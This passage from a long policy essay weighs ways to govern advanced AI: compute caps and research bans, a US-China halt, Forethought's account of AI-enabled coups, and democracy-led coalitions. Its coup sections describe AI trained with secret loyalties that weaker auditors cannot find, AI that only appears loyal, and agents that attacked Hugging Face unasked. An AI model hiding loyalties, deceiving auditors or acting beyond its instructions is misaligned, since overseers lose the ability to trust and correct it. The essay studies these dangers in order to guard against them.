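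A hundredfold improvement over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year, and at that pace the graphics card would take about 26 years to become dangerous. But the experiments leave out better training data, which Epoch AI suspects explains much of recent progress. They also stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the findings about large runs are extrapolated from much smaller ones. Three years and 26 years both seem possible, and a range that wide makes an inspectorate hard to design.

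Long before then, inspectors would have to look beyond large data centres. An H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies about 1,300 H100s for three months, and a run of 4×10²² needs only sixteen for a month. In 2025 sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, which a university department or a medium-sized company can afford. Inspectors who started with a short list of very large buildings would have to know about every such purchase in the world. After that, they would have to monitor gaming computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

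The EA Forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which it cannot catch training runs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives the example of a single consumer GPU being enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Two developments could make that point arrive sooner. People may learn to train one model across many small clusters without attracting notice, in which case Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Or somebody may train a dangerous model before the halt begins. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious foreign government that every copy is gone. If such a model already existed, the authorities would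 have to police the use of AI as well as its training.

### Banning the research

The obvious way to stop the limit from falling is to stop the research that lowers it. Scher and colleagues propose restricting that research, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady yearly improvement. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power that limits on chips would miss it.

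A cap on computing would probably slow the research, but enough ideas would get through that the limit would still have to fall. The finding that the largest gains appear only in large runs supports the first point, since a cap would prevent those runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) supports the second. It catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading models and finds that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. The two findings are compatible because the 2025 paper counts innovations without weighing how much each was worth.

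So a long halt probably needs a research ban, which involves a different kind of power from a limit on chips. Inspectors can enforce a chip limit by counting chips, but to enforce a research ban they have to find out what people are working on, which could mean regular interviews with researchers and a say in where they move. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes over 20 ways for states to check on one another's research, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. It favours automated reviews that bring in a human only when necessary, and protection for whistleblowers, which needs no new technology.

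Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people currently have the skills to advance general AI, and they want exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. But they would extend the ban to other approaches if those began to look capable of producing superintelligence, so the ban's scope would depend on how the science develops. Interviews would also miss research done by AI systems. A research ban therefore delays the need to inspect home computers, but it requires supervising a branch of science in the meantime.

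### A halt by agreement

Scher and colleagues' proposal is the consensual version of this kind of governance, and the most detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition and make up the initial Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could train below 10²². The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that much compute to train.

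The coalition finds the world's existing AI chips through purchase records, power consumption, intelligence work and surprise inspections, and tracks new ones from the factory. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s together outside a monitored building. People can keep using existing models. Countries that refuse to join face export controls and sanctions. If a project gets close to superintelligence, members may disrupt it by other means, presumably including force.

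These rules leave less margin for error than they appear to, because the chip limit works only if the research ban does. Sixteen H100s at full speed could reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the forbidden level of 10²⁴ in about two years. If algorithms kept improving tenfold a year, after two years the same sixteen chips could match the results of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a week.

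The halt would last until the dangers were under control, possibly for decades. One condition for lifting it might be years of success in alignment research. The proposal concedes that the political will does not exist yet, and that leaders might one day have to either let a secret project build superintelligence first or abandon the agreement and build it themselves.

Gan's model gives another reason to expect trouble over such a long period. Two countries stop advancing their AI but keep buying chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen position when the pause begins, but less than six months two years later. As this warning time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months.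 If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. The exact months depend on invented payoffs, but a halt meant to last decades would apparently need some control over both how much computing power the world accumulates and how people use it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper from the same institute, compares an agreed halt with an American project that races ahead and takes unilateral control of AI worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the American project as high-risk for war, for losing control of AI, and for bad values or a bad regime becoming permanent. They rate the halt as low-risk for the first two and medium-risk for the third. These are judgements by people who favour a halt, so the medium rating is more informative than the high one, since it shows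 that even supporters of a halt don't think consent removes that third risk.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a body strong enough to hold back every rival is a single point of failure. Bostrom writes that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured such a body, it might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, or let an intolerant majority hunt for people with unusual beliefs. He also expects a world institution to be remote from the people it governs and prone to drift from their interests.

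His earlier essay on singletons gives a partial answer: a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. That would preserve examples for others to learn from. It would not help if the singleton's leaders were the problem, since they would also decide which societies to keep.

In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson raised different doubts about a draft of Bostrom's paper. Bostrom had said little about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considered them already well known. Hanson replied that someone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look as hard for new reasons to want less. He also had not seen data showing that the damage small groups can do grows over time. The post quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Hanson also worried that extreme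 cases lead to bad policy, partly because existing institutions handle them especially badly.

On the missing data, AI is a better case for Bostrom than guns or poison, because nearly every estimate shows the cost of reaching a given AI capability falling fast. But a trend in what people can build doesn't establish a trend in harm. Hanson's complaint about the neglected drawbacks seems fair, and Bostrom more or less accepts it, since he says an overall verdict would have to weigh them.

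Bostrom's main reply to the fear of tyranny is that his argument supports only a narrow kind of power. The authorities need to be able to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. They don't need to make countries cooperate on anything else. This limits the powers his argument can justify, but the same equipment could still be used for other purposes, since a camera that can recognise someone building a bomb can also recognise someone holding a political meeting.

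Scher and colleagues can make this reply more strongly because they mostly want to monitor chips, and a device that reports whether a data centre is training a new model reveals very little about anyone's politics. They also argue that the alternative is worse, since without a halt perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. But monitoring chips protects people less as the limit on training falls. Once dangerous training fits on ordinary hardware, enforcing the limit requires watching the people who own it, which brings the proposal closer to the Panopticon.

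Bostrom suggests building the safeguard into the surveillance system itself, so that it operates only if several independent parties give permission and shows each official only the information he or she needs. He thinks this may be technically possible but doesn't say how likely it is to happen. The safeguard also requires parties that are able to refuse. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China could each withdraw and restart their own AI projects, which gives each some leverage over the other. A single actor with a decisive advantage could build the same rule into its own system, but nobody else could stop it from removing the rule later.

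## The case that the holder will take power for itself

A safeguard that requires several parties' permission works only while those parties can refuse. Some people expect advanced AI to remove that ability, both in the holder's own country and abroad. On this view, the reason for building the capability to stop rivals matters little, because whoever controls it will be able to use it for their own ends.

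The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a few people who use AI in place of the many human supporters that coups have needed until now. The paper is about AI systems, not yet built, that surpass top human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking, weapons design and other skills useful for taking power, and that can also control robots.

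### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can stall, leak, strike or refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who thinks other units will resist has a good reason not to attempt a coup.

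AI could do the work of all these people. The paper estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain for a given amount of computation, AI companies could afford to run one to ten billion copies by 2030. The copies would work around the clock, about five times a person's hours, so they would amount to 5 to 50 billion workers, compared with three to four billion in the world's labour force. This estimate depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, and physical work, such as guarding a building, would also require robots. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1.

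Someone plotting a coup would not need to automate everything. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. The critical moment would therefore come when loyal machines could do what those battalions did, which may be long before machines could run the country's hospitals. Later, as AI took over more jobs, strikes would put less pressure on the new ruler, who could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

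Until then the plotter needs people to buy the robots, install the software and dismiss the soldiers. They may have no reason to object, because they will see a procurement contract or a new system that saves money, rather than a request to approve a coup.

### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three developments that would make such a coup much easier: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI that is secretly loyal to somebody, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

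AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. Leaders like subordinates who obey them, and a head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably ask military AI to follow orders. Designers might train a system to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief without deciding which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities would disagree about what is legal, and the system might obey the leader. A war or a pandemic would leave less time to settle such questions before deployment.

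A secretly loyal system would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a certain condition is met. In 2025 the paper described this deception as basic and easy to discover, and said detection should improve too. But it warned that the company with the best AI might be able to hide things from auditors with weaker AI.

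Fewer organisations may stay at the AI frontier, because training costs are rising and whoever automates AI research first may pull ahead. Within each organisation, managers will restrict dangerous systems to fewer people. In a milder case in 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release and gave it only to its own staff, a small set of customers, and partners such as Apple and JP Morgan Chase, which would use it to find and fix security flaws. That was probably the responsible choice, but it left one company deciding who could prepare for the new threat first.

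Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. Someone with far better AI than anyone else can get better advice on persuading an institution to accept obedient AI systems, and can hide a loyalty that others lack the means to detect.

### A route inside a leading state

Suppose a head of state puts all frontier AI development under one new agency for national security. The legislature can withhold the money, the companies can sue and the courts can rule against the plan. If the plan goes ahead, the head of state can restrict the strongest systems to a few senior officials. Most outsiders no longer know what those systems can do, so the people best placed to object are the agency's engineers and any legislators with the right to inspect it.

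Much of a leader's AI-assisted takeover could look like ordinary politics. AI advisers could help the leader's party win elections, find legal loopholes and choose which opponents to investigate. Governments often lack the staff to use their powers fully, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. Voters, journalists and judges could still resist, although each step may be lawful. The leader could then replace officials with AI, including those in electoral commissions and other bodies meant to check the executive. Officials could resign in protest, but that would also help a leader who wanted their posts empty.

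Meanwhile, the armed forces replace soldiers with autonomous systems. Officers, suppliers and lawyers can insist before deployment that the systems refuse illegal orders, but once the systems are deployed, only they and the remaining human units can refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the leader doesn't need military AI because no meaningful opposition is left by the time he dissolves the legislature.

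### A route inside a company

A chief executive has far less force than a president, but fewer people are watching. If AI takes over research as it has taken over most of the coding, the company will need fewer researchers, who are the employees most likely to notice something wrong. The executive could ask for unrestricted, unmonitored use of the best model, perhaps to save time. The board and the security team can refuse only if they hear about the request.

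An executive who gets that access might have the company's AI build a secret loyalty into its successors. Outside auditors could find it, and so could the government's testers when the company sold its systems to the armed forces. But if the company were far enough ahead, its own AI might be the only tool good enough to check its products.

Forethought also describes an openly industrial route, in which a company earns trillions of dollars, builds factories and robots, and uses them to make weapons when the government tries to break it up. This route seems less plausible than the others because the government could regulate or seize the company at any time before the factories were ready. It would work only if officials saw the company gaining the means to raise an army and waited too long to act.

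OpenAI's history gives some idea of how a company's internal checks perform under strain. Its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff protested, he returned within days, and a new board took over. Employees do have the power to refuse, but here they used it to support the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

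More evidence came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Former technology chief Mira Murati testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She said he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Board members and executives also testified that he resisted oversight by the board of directors. Altman mostly asked the lawyers questioning him to point him to specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Musk runs a competing AI company, so his lawyers had a strong motive to bring out such testimony. Even so, a safety board can't stop a release if staff believe they don't need its approval.

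### From one country to the whole world

Forethought argues that seizing one country could lead to seizing the world if rapid AI progress gave the leading country extreme dominance over all others, since whoever took over that country would inherit its position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei suggests how large the gap might be by comparing a nation with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

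The step from a coup to dominating other countries requires several more assumptions. The lead has to be decisive, but leading labs are currently only months apart. It also has to survive the coup, which might drive away engineers, allies and foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment. States with nuclear weapons have to be unable or unwilling to use them in response. And the ruler has to want to dominate other countries, though many dictators have been content to rule their own.

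The step is much shorter if the country can already stop rivals. If a democratic government had built a worldwide system for finding and blocking dangerous AI projects, with its voters' approval, anyone who later seized that government would also control the system. They could then keep other countries from catching up without having to conquer them. Foreign governments, which might otherwise have helped the opposition or threatened to intervene, would have lost much of their leverage. This is a serious problem for plans to use a decisive lead once and then stop, because the people who promise to stop may not be the ones who end up with the capability.

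According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, AI-enabled concentration of power is likely to reinforce itself, since those in power would probably use their advantage to secure their regime, perhaps for a very long time.

### What lab leaders said in 2026

Some of the people closest to having such power say that nobody should have it. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He wrote that they have the data centres, the models and the expertise, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could in theory brainwash. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said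 he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". By June he was writing that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

Altman made a similar point in September, when he posted that the results "could be extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. In May he testified that OpenAI's founders did not want any one person in charge of AGI, and that Musk had asked for total control of a proposed for-profit company, promising to reduce it over time. Altman did not believe the promise because, in his experience with startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. By Altman's account, when the founders asked what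 would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children.

Each side in the trial accused the other's leader of wanting control, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist paid by Musk's lawyers to testify as an expert, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. He considered the winner-take-all struggle itself a threat to humanity.

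All these men have an interest in presenting somebody else as the danger, and none has slowed down enough to fall behind. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Amodei's company was winning when he proposed that the industry slow down. Karpf would take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

The statements show that insiders worry about this risk too, but they don't predict what anyone would do with a decisive advantage. Laboratory experiments couldn't tell us much about that either, because the power a researcher can give volunteers, such as control over other volunteers' pay for an afternoon, is far smaller than command of an army that never refuses orders. Altman's observation about founders at least concerns people with something real to lose, though it is one man's impression and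 he was testifying against a rival.

The argument doesn't require power to corrupt everyone. If control of the capability passes between many people over the years, one person willing to abuse it may be enough. That person might start with decent motives, such as a sincere fear of what would happen if somebody worse took over.

### Objections

Competition between labs is one reason for optimism. Altman would prefer several competing AI efforts with different approaches, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, and Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be considerably more dangerous. Several projects of similar strength could share in supplying the armed forces and use their systems to monitor one another's. But competition can't check a holder that can stop every rival. Competition among American companies would also do little to restrain an American president with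 authority over all of them.

Institutions might also be harder to overcome than these scenarios suggest, because a plot could fail at many points. A large shift in power is hard to hide from those who lose by it, and in a democracy they include parties, courts, state governments and wealthy companies. Armies are also cautious about handing weapons to machines.

The reply is mostly about speed. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in that time. He considers the combination of rapid progress and the great power that intelligence confers highly favorable to a surprise seizure of power. This makes sense for a sudden coup but is less convincing for the slow route through elections and new appointments. Opponents would then have years to react, though they might disagree for most of that time about whether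 anything was wrong.

AI soldiers might be able to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers can, and in principle they might do so more reliably because nobody can threaten their families. But somebody has to write their instructions, and Forethought finds a danger in each of three ways to handle cases where those instructions are unclear. A system that follows what the writers intended gives them hidden power. One that defers completely to a committee would let the committee stage a coup, and one that interprets the text for itself might accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought recommends testing an enormous number of strange cases in advance. Developers also often keep versions of their models with few safeguards for internal use, and a refusal built into the public version does not restrain someone with access to those.

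Unreliable AI is a problem for would-be dictators too. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. A plotter who couldn't be sure of controlling such agents would be taking a huge risk. This might deter some people, but only if they can see that the AI is unreliable. Forethought notes that a leader could stage a coup with AI that only appears loyal, and then lose power to the AI.

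One objection is that the argument could encourage the seizure of power it warns about. Someone who believes a rival is about to seize power permanently has a strong reason to move first. A government could install its own supporters in the labs and describe this as protection against a coup, and it might even believe that. Altman has made a related point about fear of AI. In an August podcast quoted in TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, he described people so worried about the risks that they wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He thinks this fear could help bring about control by a few, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026).

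Forethought hopes that powerful people will support common protections while none of them knows who will be in a position to take over. This uncertainty gives everyone a good reason to agree now. That reason gets weaker as one project pulls ahead, because its leaders can then guess that the protections will mainly restrain them.

### Safeguards and what they leave open

Most of the proposed safeguards try to keep some people able to refuse, or to make the AI refuse in their place.

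| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups | Obedience to an illegal order | Harmful orders that are legal, disputed laws, and copies without the safeguards |
| Independent audits of models, training data and code | Secret loyalties | Loyalties that weaker auditors can't find, and companies that limit access |
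| Dividing command of military AI among several people | A coup on one person's orders | A leader who can dismiss or replace those people |
| Buying military AI from several suppliers | One developer controlling the whole force | Suppliers that all rely on the same lab's AI |
| Sharing the strongest systems with legislators, auditors and others | Exclusive access | Theft or misuse by more people, and unequal computing power |
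| Letting courts switch off autonomous weapons | Armed forces that ignore the constitution | A government that controls the courts or removes the switch |

Amodei makes the last of these proposals. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give people facing government action a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on domestic citizens and that only human soldiers should deal with a human insurrection. Either weapons rule would restore the need for soldiers who agree to act, provided the country still has enough of them.

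Some companies have begun to let outsiders monitor them from within. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. He wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators' main task is to look for unsafe AI, but they might also notice an executive using a model that nobody else may use. Until a law requires this access, the company can presumably revoke it. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission, and Amodei thinks the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

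Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to taking power, but gives two reasons to want them anyway. First, the leader would need another party's consent to change some of them, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to a government. Second, many people who would never work for years towards a coup might still take an easy opportunity, so removing easy opportunities could prevent most attempts. The second reason seems stronger, because an American president who can already compel companies to accept defence contracts might find a way around their terms.

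The paper also recommends against merging frontier AI into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It acknowledges that a single project could be more secure and would have less reason to race, so guarding against a coup may increase other risks. Amodei's restrictions involve a similar compromise. They would limit what a democratic government can do to its own citizens, but he would let it use autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, and he wants democracies to gain and keep a lead in AI.

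## The case for an order led by democracies

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he fears what autocracies would do with the same power. People who share his view hope that a group of democracies could get far enough ahead to set the main rules on terms that most other states would accept. Countries would join because membership would benefit them, just as many joined the alliances and trade agreements that the United States sponsored after 1945. Members would keep their own parliaments, armies and taxes.

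### Two proposals from 2024

The best-known version appears in a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, which is mostly about AI's benefits. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" as a stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this strategy to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the offer was better for them than competing with a stronger opponent.

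He hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without a serious rival. But Moscow still had thousands of nuclear warheads then, so Washington could not simply dictate to it. A coalition that could neutralise such weapons, and stay that strong forever, would be close to a singleton, even if it behaved gently.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had published *Situational Awareness* four months earlier. He expected AGI around 2027 and thought the American government would have to take charge of building superintelligence, partly because startups could not protect their secrets from foreign spies. He wanted a lead of a year or two rather than a month or two, so that the builders would have time to stop and fix safety problems. Under his plan, close allies would join the project, and a wider group of countries would get civilian benefits for agreeing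 not to build superintelligence themselves. Once it was clear to China that the United States would win, the United States would offer not to interfere with China and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety rules and a ban on proliferation. The offer might prevent a last desperate attack.

Aschenbrenner's offer to rivals would have left their governments alone. Amodei was still arguing in January 2026 that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The Chinese Communist Party might consider Aschenbrenner's offer, but it seems unlikely to accept an order whose leaders are working to weaken it.

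Events have not followed either plan so far. Private companies still build the strongest American models, and no country is far enough ahead to make an offer to a beaten rival.

### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei now wants the leaders to slow down as well as stay ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and whatever coordination is possible with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

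According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the essay holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to provide "breathing room" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

In 2024 the lead was mainly a means of winning, but now it also provides time to work on safety, and each month used that way shrinks it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If every American lab took one six-week delay while Chinese labs carried on, that would use up between 12 and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. Amodei would like an extra year or two, which is at least as long as the whole lead, so he needs a bigger lead, an agreement with China,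 or both.

Anthropic's co-founder is pursuing both a wider AI lead and negotiated limits. Tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and stolen models could widen the lead over the next three to five years and make later limits easier to negotiate, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first agreements would be narrow, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself might come later. He considers a full global pause unlikely. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks any deal needs either strong verification or limits modest enough that cheating would not give an existential military advantage.

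Part 2, published in November, takes the same approach. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Most of the essay is about domestic law. It proposes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and rules to pace the frontier generally. Some people worry that China will catch up. Amodei replies that there are other ways to slow China and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees with this, though he thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

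Neither government has taken up the plan. Kumari reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The White House has, however, set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

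### The terms of membership

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes the coalition most fully. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another with AI, and coordinate safety rules and responses to unemployment. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. The table shows what that would mean for different countries, including some drawbacks that the essay only implies.

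| Country | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Allies' factories, equipment and political support | Sole control of its best technology, and some freedom in how it uses AI at home |
| Founding ally | Chips, shared defence, quicker access to new medicines | Sales to adversaries, and much of its ability to defend itself alone |
| Less democratic state that joins later | The same benefits, once it meets the standards | AI-powered repression, and the option of playing the two sides against each other |
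| China, if it joined | Access to the supply chain and an end to a costly contest | Its hope of military parity, and surveillance tools on which its rulers rely |
| State that stays out | Freedom from the coalition's rules | Chips, equipment and protection |

The Netherlands, for example, is an ally whose company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. As a member, the country would get a share in the best AI and in the military protection that AI provides, but ASML would lose much of its Chinese business.

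Amodei writes that each nation would retain "full authority over its own affairs". This is true in that a country can refuse to sign or later withdraw, but a member could not sell chips to whomever it liked or monitor its citizens however it liked. Somebody would also have to decide when a member had broken the rules, and the essay proposes no court or voting procedure for this. If the United States supplies most of the computing power, American officials will probably decide in practice.

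### Why weaker states accept a leader

International relations scholars have long asked why states put up with a hegemon. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave one answer in *The World in Depression* (1973), which argues that the slump of the 1930s became so deep and long partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabiliser keeps its markets open in bad times and lends when nobody else will. Small countries benefit from this while contributing little, as they do from safe shipping lanes or a nuclear guarantee, so they may prefer having a leader even if they resent it.

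Weaker states also have reason to fear a leading state, because one strong enough to protect them is strong enough to exploit them, or to withdraw. G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares how leading states dealt with this fear in the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. In his account, the winner can dominate the others, abandon them, or bind itself and them into common institutions. If it binds itself, it gives up some freedom of action now. In return, weaker states go along willingly, which takes fewer resources than forcing them, and the institutions may go on serving the winner's interests after its relative power declines.

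Ikenberry thinks the settlement of 1945 went furthest in this direction and was the most durable. The United States tied itself to NATO and to the new economic institutions, where allies could argue with it. Its open political system also let them see what it was planning and lobby against it. Because of this openness, he expects democracies to make such promises more believable than autocracies can. In 1919, by contrast, the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations that Woodrow Wilson had designed.

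America's alliances with Western Europe and Japan survived the Soviet collapse, which fits Ikenberry's theory better than the alternative explanation that these countries accepted American leadership because they feared the Soviet Union. Still, there have been only a handful of such settlements, and most of the evidence for the theory comes from the American one.

Ikenberry's theory supports Amodei's plan only up to a point. In it, the winner limits itself because coercion takes many resources and because it expects to decline. A coalition with a decisive AI advantage might have neither reason. It could use machines to enforce its rules with few resources, and if it expected an "eternal 1991", it would have no future weakness to prepare for. A larger lead therefore reduces the leader's need for the bargain that is supposed to make its lead acceptable.

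The best reply is that nobody has that advantage yet, and the United States still depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to build its AI. Its allies could use this dependence to demand commitments to share control before the lead is decisive. Whether those commitments would hold afterwards depends on how they work, but the allies would at least have agreed to them while they could still refuse.

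### Consent when refusal is futile

David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor peasant does not consent to his ruler merely by staying in the country, just as a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when his only way off is to jump into the sea. A small state is in a rather similar position if it joins the coalition because its only alternative is to have no chips and no defence against AI-driven drones.

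The two Cold War alliances differed in how their leading powers treated a member that said no. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, and they did. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet tanks crushed its government within days. France's decision to stay in the wider alliance is therefore some evidence of what the French wanted, while Hungary's continued membership of the Pact is not evidence of what Hungarians wanted.

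A government that disliked the coalition's terms could currently build on Chinese open models instead. These made up 41% of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2025, according to figures Kumari takes from Fortune, and by one company's measure they could do about 75% of engineering tasks at around a fifth of the price of American models. But Amodei's plan is to make staying outside the coalition "less and less attractive", partly by holding back China, which supplies the alternative. If the plan worked completely, every remaining state might join, and nobody could tell how many of them wanted to.

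Citizens of the leading democracies could complain too. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for the project of building AI that replaces people. Lovely quotes Amodei's answer that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Elections can provide such a process within the United States, but people in Kenya or Indonesia can't vote in them.

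Defenders can point out that unequal bargains sometimes become voluntary. West Germany and Japan had no choice about American power in 1945, but decades later, as rich democracies with capable armed forces, both still wanted their alliances with the United States. This is a decent argument for judging the order by what members do once they are strong enough to leave. But the leader has to let them become that strong, and a coalition intent on keeping every possible rival far behind might not.

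### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a different criticism, arguing that the assumptions that would justify a race for the lead in superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. The first assumption is that superintelligence gives whoever builds it a decisive military advantage, so that even nuclear weapons no longer deter. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

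War is the earliest danger. If Beijing believes that an American project will soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, it has a reason to attack while they still work, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. China might not attack if it didn't grasp the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It might also hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Hiding the project would be hard because of the size of its data centres. Keeping out Chinese spies would help protect the American lead, but it could also make an attack more likely.

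A country that avoids war still has to control the AI it has built. An AI able to defeat every army on Earth would be the worst thing to lose control of. A decisive lead would also probably require a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up or intervene if progress were slower. Such a jump would leave little time to work out how to control the AI.

Even if control succeeds, the few people in charge of the system could still seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman think the best case might be enlightened despotism, which would be inconsistent with defending the American constitution.

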